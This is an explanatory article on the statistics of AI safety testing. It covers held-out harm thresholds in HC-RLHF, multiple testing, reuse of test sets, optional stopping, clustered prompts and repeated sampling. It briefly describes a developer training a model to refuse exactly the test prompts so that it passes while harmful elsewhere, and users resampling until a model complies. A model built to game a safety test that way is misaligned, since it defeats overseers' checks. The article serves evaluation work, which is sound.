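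A harder problem is that the comparisons cannot determine which cost separates harmful from harmless responses. The comparison formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to the cost of every response leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Safe RLHF, the 2023 method that HC-RLHF extends, adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out but still treat responses with costs above zero as harmful. To make the threshold meaningful, a developer could have people label some responses as harmful or harmless and choose τ from those labels before the test.

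Even if zero correctly separates harmful responses from harmless ones, an average cost of at most zero allows many harmful responses, because negative costs offset positive ones. If 40 percent of responses have a cost of 6 and the rest have a cost of −4, the average is exactly zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless responses cannot cancel harmful ones this way because no cost is negative.

The guarantee also applies only to a learned model's scores, which may differ from people's judgments of harm, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The developer must keep the safety prompts out of the cost model's training data. Otherwise the model's scores on those prompts may differ from its scores on new ones, and the split no longer ensures a valid test.

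### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF by training three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model rated at least 97 percent of HC-RLHF's responses as safe in every group they reported. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two versions were equally harmful, the HC-RLHF version would be judged less harmful in at least 46 of the 75 untied comparisons about 3 percent of the time.

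To check the guarantee, they ran the full procedure 30 times with the smallest model, 1,000 training samples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They then estimated each returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe by this estimate.

If the 30 trials were independent, the exact bound for zero failures would put the failure rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just under the permitted 10 percent. However, the datasets were bootstrap resamples, so they are independent only if the data pool is treated as fixed. The 9.5 percent bound therefore applies to further resamples from that pool, and an unusual pool could have affected all 30 trials in the same way.

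The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the safety test works, because none of the candidates was unsafe. Training had pushed the average cost well below the threshold τ, so a rule that released every candidate would have produced the same results. A more demanding check would be to submit models whose average cost is slightly above τ and count how often they pass.

A second experiment varied the threshold for Llama 3.2-3B, with a training set of 72,000 samples and 4,000 reserved for the safety test.

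| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial is too few to estimate a failure rate. The difference at −9 and −12 is expected, because HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint. A developer could also run this held-out test on a model trained with Safe RLHF, and the same guarantee would apply.

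### Several attempts and several candidates

The guarantee covers only one attempt. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will probably change something and try again. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of ten tests with independent data is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

UMass' *Advanced Topics* tells users to collect new safety data after each "No Solution Found". New data keep each test valid on its own, but they don't lower the 40 percent figure, which already assumes new data for every test. The developer must also divide δ among the attempts. With δ = 0.005 for each of ten tests, the chance that an unsafe model ever passes is at most 5 percent. If the number of attempts is unknown, attempt t can use δ/(t(t + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than δ.

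Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the worst case for a search among candidates, in which all 100 were slightly worse than the rules allowed. Each candidate had 2,048 independent scores. When they tested every candidate at the 5 percent level and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5 percent of trials. Testing each at the 0.05 percent level instead, to correct for the 100 tests, reduced this to 3.0 percent. Scores were also independent between candidates, which makes the uncorrected rule look worse than it would for similar versions of one model.

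With 4,000 scores between 0 and 1, dividing δ = 0.05 by ten widens the Hoeffding margin only from 0.019 to 0.026. A small δ also makes the t bound's normal approximation less reliable. If the scores have a skewness of 5, the bound's actual failure rate is about 0.8 percent when the nominal rate is 0.5 percent, a much larger relative error than the increase from 10 to 11 percent.

Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among them. The developer ranks the candidates using development data, tests them in that order at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Any candidate that passed before then is eligible for release. The developer can release an unsafe model only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If the ranking is poor, a weak candidate near the top can end the testing before better ones are tried.

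If a model must pass a test in every harm category, each test can use the full δ rather than a share of it. An unsafe model exceeds the limit in at least one category, and the test for that category rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding categories makes it harder for a safe model to pass, because each test is another chance to fail by bad luck.

Zhang and colleagues also examined a weaker rule, which releases a model unless the data show significant harm. With 32 categories and 512 examples in each, this rule released a harmful candidate in 99.7 percent of trials. A test that required evidence of safety in every category released it in 2.6 percent. Under the weaker rule, noisy data make a harmful model more likely to be released, because its harm is less likely to reach significance.

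If a new model fails the test, this procedure returns the existing model, or incumbent. The incumbent is a better-defined fallback than the base model in HC-RLHF, because the test only requires that a new model be at most a set tolerance worse than the incumbent. But the procedure needs a lot of data. On a digit-recognition task with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 0.03, the Hoeffding margin was about 0.4, and every proposed update failed. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 6,700 examples per digit. Tolerances also add up over repeated releases. Ten updates that each lose 2 percentage points can leave a model 20 points worse than the original, unless the developer always compares with the same fixed model.

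### Feedback from a reused test set

New safety data can be expensive, so developers often reuse old data. Dividing δ by the number of tests may then not be enough, because each new candidate can depend on what earlier tests revealed about the data. In an extreme case, a developer who sees the safety prompts could train a model to refuse exactly those prompts, and the model would pass with a perfect score even if it were harmful on all other prompts.

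The effect of reusing the test set depends on how much the developer learns from it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measure this by counting the possible histories of feedback. Suppose the developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops after the first pass. Then the only possible history before attempt t is t − 1 failures. Given the development data and any random choices made in training, that history determines the next candidate, whatever the safety data contain. The bound is therefore valid for that candidate, and using δ/(t(t + 1)) at attempt t keeps the probability that any of the bounds fails to at most δ on a single reused test set.

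Suppose instead that the developer sees each average score rounded to one of 100 values. Before the tenth attempt, the developer could have seen any of up to 100⁹ sequences of scores, and each could lead to a different candidate. To cover all of them, the tester has to divide that attempt's share of δ by 100⁹. With 4,000 scores between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin at the tenth attempt is 0.078, compared with 0.031 if the developer learns only that the earlier candidates failed.

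Sun and colleagues developed the argument for AI agents that keep improving a system and use the same benchmark to decide which changes to adopt. In each round, an agent proposes K changes and learns only which one, if any, the benchmark accepted. If p changes were accepted before round t, there are C(t − 1, p)·K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p successful rounds. Each comparison gets the failure probability

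δ(t, p) = δ·w·v / [C(t − 1, p)·K^(p + 1)],

with w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The additional factor K in the denominator accounts for the K candidates in the current round.

The researchers tested this rule on a program that classifies forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and they repeated the process with 30 random seeds. With 2,000 test examples, an uncontrolled method that always took the change with the best positive score accepted 75 changes, nearly 20 percent of the total, that didn't improve accuracy on separate data. The new rule accepted no such changes and still improved accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for the uncontrolled method.

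Dividing δ equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also led to no false acceptances, but the gain was only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore shows that the new rule allocates δ more efficiently, because it assigns more to early rounds, but not that equal division fails when a test set is reused.

Reusing real benchmarks seems to have caused less overfitting than is possible in theory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason, discussed in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so choosing among them leaves little room to exploit noise.

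This evidence may not carry over to safety tests with several harm categories. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) argues that experience with single-score leaderboards does not necessarily apply to benchmarks with many criteria. In its analysis, the test set for such a benchmark must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, even if developers learn only which model is approximately the best. Developers also have commercial reasons to look for weaknesses in a test, and a safety threshold gives them a specific score to aim for.

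### Stopping when the result looks good

Optional stopping means testing until the result looks good, which is a form of repetition within one test. Automated systems can do this without anyone intending it. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers systems that keep generating and checking answers, such as programs run against unit tests, until one looks good enough to release. Even if each check has only a tiny chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one is misleading grows with the number of checks.

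With the exact bound for pass-or-fail tests, checking after every output quickly raises the chance that a system passes. Suppose the threshold is a harm rate of 5 percent, δ is 0.05, and the system's true rate is exactly 5 percent. The bound reaches the threshold after 59 outputs with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two, or 153 with three. A tester who commits to 59 outputs passes this system 4.8 percent of the time. If the tester instead checks after every output and continues after a failure, the chance of passing it rises to 7.5 percent by output 93, 9.3 percent by 124, and 10.6 percent by 153.

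A confidence sequence solves this problem, because its bounds U₁, U₂, … all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a simple two-sided version by giving each sample size n its own share of δ. For an upper bound alone, the formula is

Uₙ = X̄ₙ + √(ln(1/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

This is the Hoeffding bound for scores between 0 and 1 with δₙ in place of δ. The shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

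The paper applies the method to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Researchers test an explanation by altering parts of the model and checking whether its behavior changes as predicted. They often look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and decide whether to continue. The confidence sequence lets them stop as soon as the upper bound on the explanation's error is low enough.

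The table compares Hoeffding margins for 4,000 scores between 0 and 1 at δ = 0.05.

| What the tester does | Margin |
|---|---|
| Tests one model once, at a fixed sample size | 0.019 |
| Plans ten looks in advance and divides δ equally | 0.026 |
| Tests a tenth model on the same data after reporting only nine failures | 0.031 |
| Checks after every score | 0.050 |
| Tests a tenth model on the same data after reporting nine scores, each as one of 100 values | 0.078 |

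A few planned looks therefore loosen the bound much less than constant monitoring with this formula. Betting can reduce the loosening caused by monitoring. In the game described earlier, the tester rejects a candidate mean if the gambler's final wealth is at least 1/δ. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states for such processes, limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to δ. The tester can therefore watch the gambler's wealth and, at δ = 0.05, stop as soon as it reaches 20 units.

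For the 5 percent threshold and a stake of 0.8, each harmless output multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.042 and each harmful one by 0.2. The system passes after 73 harmless outputs in a row, or after 112 harmless outputs and one harmful one. The exact test needs 59 outputs if none are harmful and 93 if one is, but the tester has to fix the sample size in advance. A system whose true harm rate is 5 percent or more has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing the betting test, however long the tester continues. The stake also determines which safe systems pass. At 0.8, those with a harm rate below about 2.5 percent are certain to pass eventually, while those between 2.5 and 5 percent may never pass. The version that picks the best stake in hindsight is unsuitable for monitoring.

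Two other methods use confidence sequences to reduce the work of testing language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions learned from past results to decide which benchmark question to ask next. *CELEUS* (2026) combines a betting-style process with approximate scores that are easier to obtain, so evaluators need full judgments for only some outputs.

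The width of a confidence sequence needs careful checking. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* claims that the margin √(ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)) is valid at every sample size, but this margin shrinks too fast relative to the random variation in the observed failure rate. When the true rate is one half, a sharp form of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually exceed the upper bound. The problem is probably small in the paper's experiments, which stopped at 40 samples, but the reported results also conflict with the stated rule. At the settings used, the rule needs at least 17 samples to approve a question, yet the paper reports an average of 9.3 samples for a group in which it approved every question.

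### Learning and testing on the same data

Splitting the data leaves less for both training and testing. This is a serious problem when effects are small and data are scarce, because the policy that looks best in one half may fail in the other. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid the split by making the choice of policy insensitive to individual data points. This property, called algorithmic stability, is closely related to differential privacy, which protects individuals' data by adding random noise to results.

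If a selection method is stable enough, its choice depends little on the random quirks of the sample. In one version of the argument, every combination of dataset and choice is at most e^η times as likely as it would be if the choice were independent of the data. A bound with failure probability δ·e^(−η) for a fixed policy then has failure probability at most δ for the selected one. At η = 1, a tester who wants a failure probability of at most 0.05 would need to compute the bound with 0.018 instead, which widens a Hoeffding margin by about 16 percent. Adding more noise to the selection makes η smaller but also makes the method more likely to choose a mediocre policy.

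Cho and colleagues use data from a randomized experiment to select among a finite set of policies. They aim to improve one outcome, such as customer retention, without letting others, such as message costs, worsen by more than a set amount. In a real text-messaging application, their method found policies that met the requirements up to 300 percent more often than other approaches, and with smaller samples. One version of the method has a guarantee that holds at every sample size, while a more powerful version has only an asymptotic guarantee, like that of the t bound.

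The case for avoiding a split is weaker for HC-RLHF. Its larger experiment needed only 4,000 safety prompts alongside a training set of 72,000. To avoid the split, a developer would also have to make the entire training process stable, usually by adding noise to every update, because fine-tuning searches a continuous space of models instead of a finite list.

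## Questions in groups and repeated answers to one prompt

A held-out set of 4,000 prompts gives 4,000 independent scores only if the tester drew each prompt separately. Many test sets contain groups of related prompts, called clusters, such as ten questions about one passage or twenty paraphrases of one harmful request. A model that fails on one prompt in a cluster will often fail on others. Clustering doesn't bias the sample average, but it makes both of the usual margins too small, because they assume that every score is independent.

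### Three benchmarks with grouped questions

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect with Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, so the ten versions of a problem form a cluster. These benchmarks measure accuracy rather than harm, but the calculation is the same for harm scores.

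The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the sample average. For independent scores it is s/√n, which Miller compares with a clustered version:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²)·Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)·(s_jc − s̄).

s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all n scores. The first term is the squared standard error for independent questions. The second takes every pair of different questions within a cluster and multiplies their differences from the average. If the average is 0.8, two correct answers contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, two wrong ones contribute 0.64, and one of each contributes −0.16. These products cancel out on average if the answers are independent, but if the model tends to get a whole passage right or wrong, their sum is positive and the standard error grows. Pairs from different clusters don't appear because the formula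 assumes that the tester drew the clusters independently.

In the earlier example of 40 prompts, each with one answer recorded ten times, the second term is about nine times the first. The variance is then ten times the naive figure, as it should be with only 40 independent scores.

The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one. The last two columns below show how often a bound that ignores the clusters would be at or above the true average, if the sample average is roughly normal and Miller's clustered standard errors are correct.

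| | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Effective sample size | Coverage of a naive 95% t bound | Coverage of a naive 95% Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 71% | 82% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 81% | 93% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 93% | over 99% |

Even the Hoeffding bound, which is usually far too cautious, fails on DROP in about 18 percent of tests. Its margin, computed as if the 9,622 scores were independent, is 0.012, which is smaller than one clustered standard error (0.0134).

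The adjustment matters only if the claim extends beyond the passages in the benchmark. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population, so a different draw would have included different passages. If the claim covers only the 2,500 MGSM questions, the naive Hoeffding bound is valid, as in the earlier example of a fixed benchmark with one fresh answer per prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the same point. Whether to adjust depends on how the researcher sampled the data, and correlation within groups does not justify adjusting on its own.

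### Correlation and effective sample size

When all clusters have the same size, a short formula gives the size of the adjustment. Let each score have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. The sum of m scores in one cluster has variance

m·σ² + m(m − 1)·ρσ²,

because there are m individual variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs. With C independent clusters and n = C·m scores in total, the variance of the average is

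C·[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect or variance inflation. It equals 1 when scores within a cluster are uncorrelated. When they are identical, it equals m, and the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

For MGSM, the variance inflation is 1.88² = 3.53 and m is 10, so 3.53 = 1 + 9ρ and ρ is about 0.28. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, where the average cluster size is 16.4, and about 0.09 for RACE-H, where it is 3.3. Those two values are probably too high, because unequal clusters inflate the variance more than equal ones with the same average size. RACE-H needs little adjustment because its clusters are small and the answers within them are only weakly related.

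A small correlation can still matter when clusters are large. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks often contain many paraphrases built from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 3.4 times what it would be with independent prompts, so the effective sample size is 29 percent of the number of prompts.

The correlation can also be close to 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates questions about industrial maintenance from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation ρ between questions from the same rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so the whole benchmark gives as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the 95 percent interval for a model with 75 percent accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the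 three leading models.

At the other extreme, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no inflation of the error for votes from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The median ratio of adjusted to unadjusted error was 1.000, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a cluster. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the number of questions needed to tell two particular models apart rises from 432 to 13,621 after an adjustment for 14 categories of question. That increase is right if the 14 categories represent a wider range of possible categories. If the claim is only about those 14, differences between them add no sampling error, so 13,621 is too high. The paper presents the adjustment as a sensitivity analysis.

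A single value of ρ may also be a poor summary of the correlation within clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's formula with a mixed-effects model, which assumes the same correlation in every cluster, an assumption Miller's formula doesn't need. If the two methods disagree, the questions in some clusters are probably much more redundant than those in others.

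### Hoeffding's bound on cluster averages

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent scores. The clusters are independent even though the questions within them are not, so the inequality applies if each cluster's average is treated as a single score. If all clusters are the same size, the average of these averages equals the average of all the scores, so the bound still applies to the same target mean.

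MGSM then has 250 scores instead of 2,500. At δ = 0.05 the margin grows from

√(ln 20 / (2 × 2,500)) = 0.024 to √(ln 20 / (2 × 250)) = 0.077.

This is the margin for the worst case, in which each cluster average is either 0 or 1. For pass-or-fail answers, that means the model gets all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, so ρ is 1 and the nine extra versions add no information.

The real averages vary less. Miller's clustered error for MGSM is 0.0162, which implies a standard deviation of 0.0162 × √250 = 0.26 between cluster averages, about half the maximum of 0.5. A t bound on the 250 averages would have a margin of 0.027. Gaffke's bound should have a similar margin and remain valid, provided the tester drew the problems at random from one population.

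Hoeffding's guarantee doesn't cover the margin of 0.046 that his formula gives for the effective sample size of 707. The effective sample size depends on ρ, which is estimated from the sample, and Hoeffding's proof doesn't allow for error in that estimate.

Clusters of unequal size complicate the repair because the average over passages can differ from the average over questions. Suppose a test has 50 passages with 2 questions each and 50 with 18 each. If the harm rate is 10 percent on the 2-question passages and 30 percent on the 18-question passages, the average over passages is 20 percent, but the average over questions is 28 percent. The tester has to decide which average the safety claim is about.

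For the average over passages, the cluster averages count equally and the margin for 100 clusters is 0.122. For the average over questions, each cluster has a weight w_c equal to its share of all the questions, and the margin becomes

√(ln(1/δ)·Σ w_c² / 2).

In the example this is 0.157, the same as for 61 clusters of equal size. The bound then covers the average for this particular mix of short and long passages. For DROP, the margin would be 0.050 if all 588 clusters were the same size, and any variation in size makes it larger.

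### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is unreliable when a test has few clusters, however many questions each contains. With a single cluster, the formula gives a standard error of almost zero, because the scores' differences from their average add up to zero. With five clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average about 20 percent too small. Using the normal multiplier of 1.645 instead of the t multiplier for five clusters, 2.13, lowers the upper bound further. Together, these errors put a 95 percent upper bound below the true average in 10.8 percent of tests, even if the cluster averages are normally distributed. With 50 clusters, the rate is about 5.5 percent.

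*GYROval* reports that a common rule in econometrics is to have at least about 50 clusters, and that tests at the 5 percent level have false-positive rates of 8 to 12 percent with 11 to 20 clusters. The three benchmarks in Miller's analysis have well over 50 clusters, but many safety tests do not.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered errors on artificial pass-or-fail data with 3 to 100 questions in total. They drew an overall success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a number d that controls how similar the clusters are. They then drew each cluster's success rate from a beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. On the smaller datasets, neither the naive nor the clustered intervals contained θ as often as they should.

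The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian one, which works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of successes in every cluster would be.
3. Resample the 10,000 values of θ in proportion to these probabilities.
4. Read the interval from the percentiles of the resampled values.

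For a 95 percent upper bound on a failure rate, the tester would score failures as 1 and take the 95th percentile.

The simulation favored this method, as it did the uniform prior for independent questions, because the data came from the model the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ, including ones where models mostly do well or mostly do badly, and coverage stayed close to the target. But the checks they describe change only θ, so the simulations give little evidence about what happens when the prior for d is wrong. Under that prior, the correlation within a cluster, 1/(1 + d), averages about 0.6, well above MGSM's 0.28.

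The choice can make a large difference when a test finds no failures. Suppose a tester tries 26 paraphrases of each of 20 harmful requests, and the model refuses all 520. Each method below gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Assumption about paraphrases of one request | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.57% |
| Correlation known to be 0.1, with failure rates that follow a beta distribution | 1.2% |
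| Correlation unknown, with the prior of Bowyer and colleagues | about 8% |
| No assumption (Gaffke's bound on the 20 cluster averages) | 13.9% |

The last figure is the exact bound for 20 trials with no failures. The paraphrases don't lower it, because the model might fail on every version of some requests and no version of others. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, the kind in the second row. But a tester who sees no failures cannot estimate ρ from the data, and has to justify the chosen value with evidence from other tests. The bound on cluster averages is the only one in the table that needs no such evidence.

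Econometricians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters. CR2 adjusts the variance estimate, and the wild cluster bootstrap simulates new data by flipping the signs of all the deviations in randomly chosen clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that both still depend on the clusters in the sample, and that some benchmarks draw their questions from only 2 to 10 sources. If a category's questions all come from one source, no method can use them to estimate how much scores would differ on questions from another source.

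### More answers or more prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester can get many different answers to one prompt. These answers also form a cluster. For each prompt, let x be the average score over all the answers the model might give, and let σ² be the variance of individual answers around x. With n independent prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the sample average is

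[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n.

The variance of the average score has two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from differences between answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second part, while adding prompts reduces both.

In Miller's example, answers score 0 or 1 and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Unlimited answers to 100 prompts therefore estimate the average no more precisely than single answers to 300 prompts.

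The limit follows from the inflation formula. Two answers to one prompt have a correlation of ρ = Var(x)/[Var(x) + E(σ²)], which is 1/3 here. K answers are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as K grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit for repeated ratings by a language model. On one dataset, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

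Suppose a tester in Miller's example collects 2,000 answers. One answer to each of 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.011. Twenty answers to each of 100 prompts give 0.030, the same as single answers to about 270 prompts. If the tester treated those clustered answers as independent, the reported standard error would be 0.011 instead of 0.030. The repaired Hoeffding margin for 100 prompts is 0.122 whether each prompt gets one answer or a thousand.

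Repeated answers can still be worth buying when prompts are expensive to write. If a new prompt costs r times as much as an answer, the number of answers per prompt that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

K = √(r·E(σ²)/Var(x)).

With r = 50 and Miller's variances, K is 10. If answers to the same prompt hardly vary, the formula gives a K below 1, so one answer per prompt is enough.

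Some testers avoid this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the claim is about the model at that setting, because it can change the average score. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, one harmful, and the probability of the harmful one is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3 across prompts. The average harm rate is then 1/3. At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, which is harmful for only a quarter of the prompts, so the test understates the harm rate.

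The analysis has to keep the prompt as its unit. Miller does this by averaging the answers to each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters in its bootstrap, so all the answers to one question stay together.

### The average harm rate and the chance that a prompt ever fails

A single answer can misrepresent how a model responds to a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 answers received different labels for 18 to 28 percent of the requests.

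For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of the 20 answers 92.5 percent of the time. The majority label of three answers matched that of all 20 95.1 percent of the time, and the majority label of ten matched it 97.8 percent of the time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced how often a single answer matched the majority of five answers at the same temperature, from 98.7 to 90.3 percent.

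Some of this variation comes from how the study assigned labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent on average across the models. The judge also added noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled the identical answers differently for nine of those requests.

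Larsen treats the majority label as the ground truth, but for estimating an average harm rate it can be worse than a single answer. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts produce a harmful answer 40 percent of the time and the rest never do. The true harm rate is 4 percent, which is also what single answers give on average. With many answers per prompt, the majority label is harmless for all 100 prompts, which suggests a rate of zero. The 92.5 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that a test with single answers gets the average harm rate wrong by 7.5 percentage points.

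Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts, comparing 3 answers per prompt with up to 100. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the test with more answers. This is expected because each additional answer is another chance to fail. It doesn't show that the average failure rate is higher than a short test would suggest.

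An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), concluded that testing with few answers systematically underestimates risk. The revised paper is more careful, and notes that the average failure rate is already above zero with one answer per prompt. One answer per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average.

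Even the revised paper attributes too much to repeated sampling. With three answers per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N scored 0.978 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. With 100 answers per prompt, using the same prompts and temperature, 80.5 percent of answers were safe, 14.1 percent failed to refuse clearly and 5.4 percent were harmful. The paper's scale gives half a point for an unclear refusal, so these answers score 0.876. The gap is about six times the standard error expected from sampling three answers per prompt, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, such as how the answers were judged or combined.

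In the earlier version, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero, 14.4 percent of answers failed, yet 81.7 percent of prompt–model pairs had no failures. If failures were independent, only 63 percent of pairs would have had none. Under a beta-binomial model, these figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.8, although part of that reflects differences between the four models. If ρ were 0.8 for a single model, 100 answers to each of 90 prompts would give only about as much information as 112 independent answers. Broadwater observes that failure estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but only around the average for those 90 prompts, which may differ from the average for other prompts.

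The chance that a prompt produces at least one harmful answer in K attempts can be much higher than the average harm rate. If each answer is harmful with probability x and the answers are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − x)^K. Suppose one system has a 1 percent chance of failure on every prompt, while another always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average harm rate of 1 percent. After 100 answers to each prompt, the first system has failed at least once on about 63 percent of prompts and the second on 1 percent.

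The average harm rate determines how many harmful answers to expect in ordinary use. The chance of ever failing matters more if someone can keep asking until the model complies. Larsen estimated that this would take a median of two attempts for the 454 prompt–model pairs with at least one compliant answer, which were 13 percent of all pairs.

A bound on the average harm rate also limits how many prompts fail at least once over repeated attempts, though often only weakly. For a given average rate μ, the expected share of prompts that fail within K attempts is highest when every prompt has the same risk, so it can't exceed 1 − (1 − μ)^K. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random, collects one answer to each and finds no failures. The exact upper bound on the average harm rate is 0.99 percent, which limits the expected share of prompts that fail within ten attempts to 9.5 percent.

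Repeated answers can improve that second bound. If the tester collects ten answers to each of the 300 prompts and again finds no failures, each prompt counts as one independent trial of whether the model fails within ten attempts. The exact bound on the share of prompts where it does falls from 9.5 percent to 0.99 percent. The bound on the average harm rate stays at 0.99 percent, because the model might still fail every time on nearly 1 percent of prompts.

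A developer therefore has to report which of the two rates a test measured. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact upper bound of 2.8 percent if the prompts are independent. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced such a response in about half of the samples, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the average harm rate.

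## Agents whose steps depend on earlier steps

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. An early mistake can affect every later step, so the steps in an episode are often strongly correlated. Whether this correlation matters for a safety bound depends on what the claim is about and what the tester counts as one observation.

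### A certificate for an agent with two stages

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) bounds the chance that an agent fails at any stage of a task. The agent in the experiments inspects records of network traffic. Its first stage sorts a record into one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and its second stage picks one of four variants of the attack. Each stage returns a set of labels and fails if the set omits the true one. A method called conformal prediction uses labeled examples to set a cutoff for each stage, so that each stage fails at most 5 percent of the time on average.

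Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the two stages, and q the probability that both fail in the same run. A run fails if either stage does, so its failure rate is

R = p₁ + p₂ − q.

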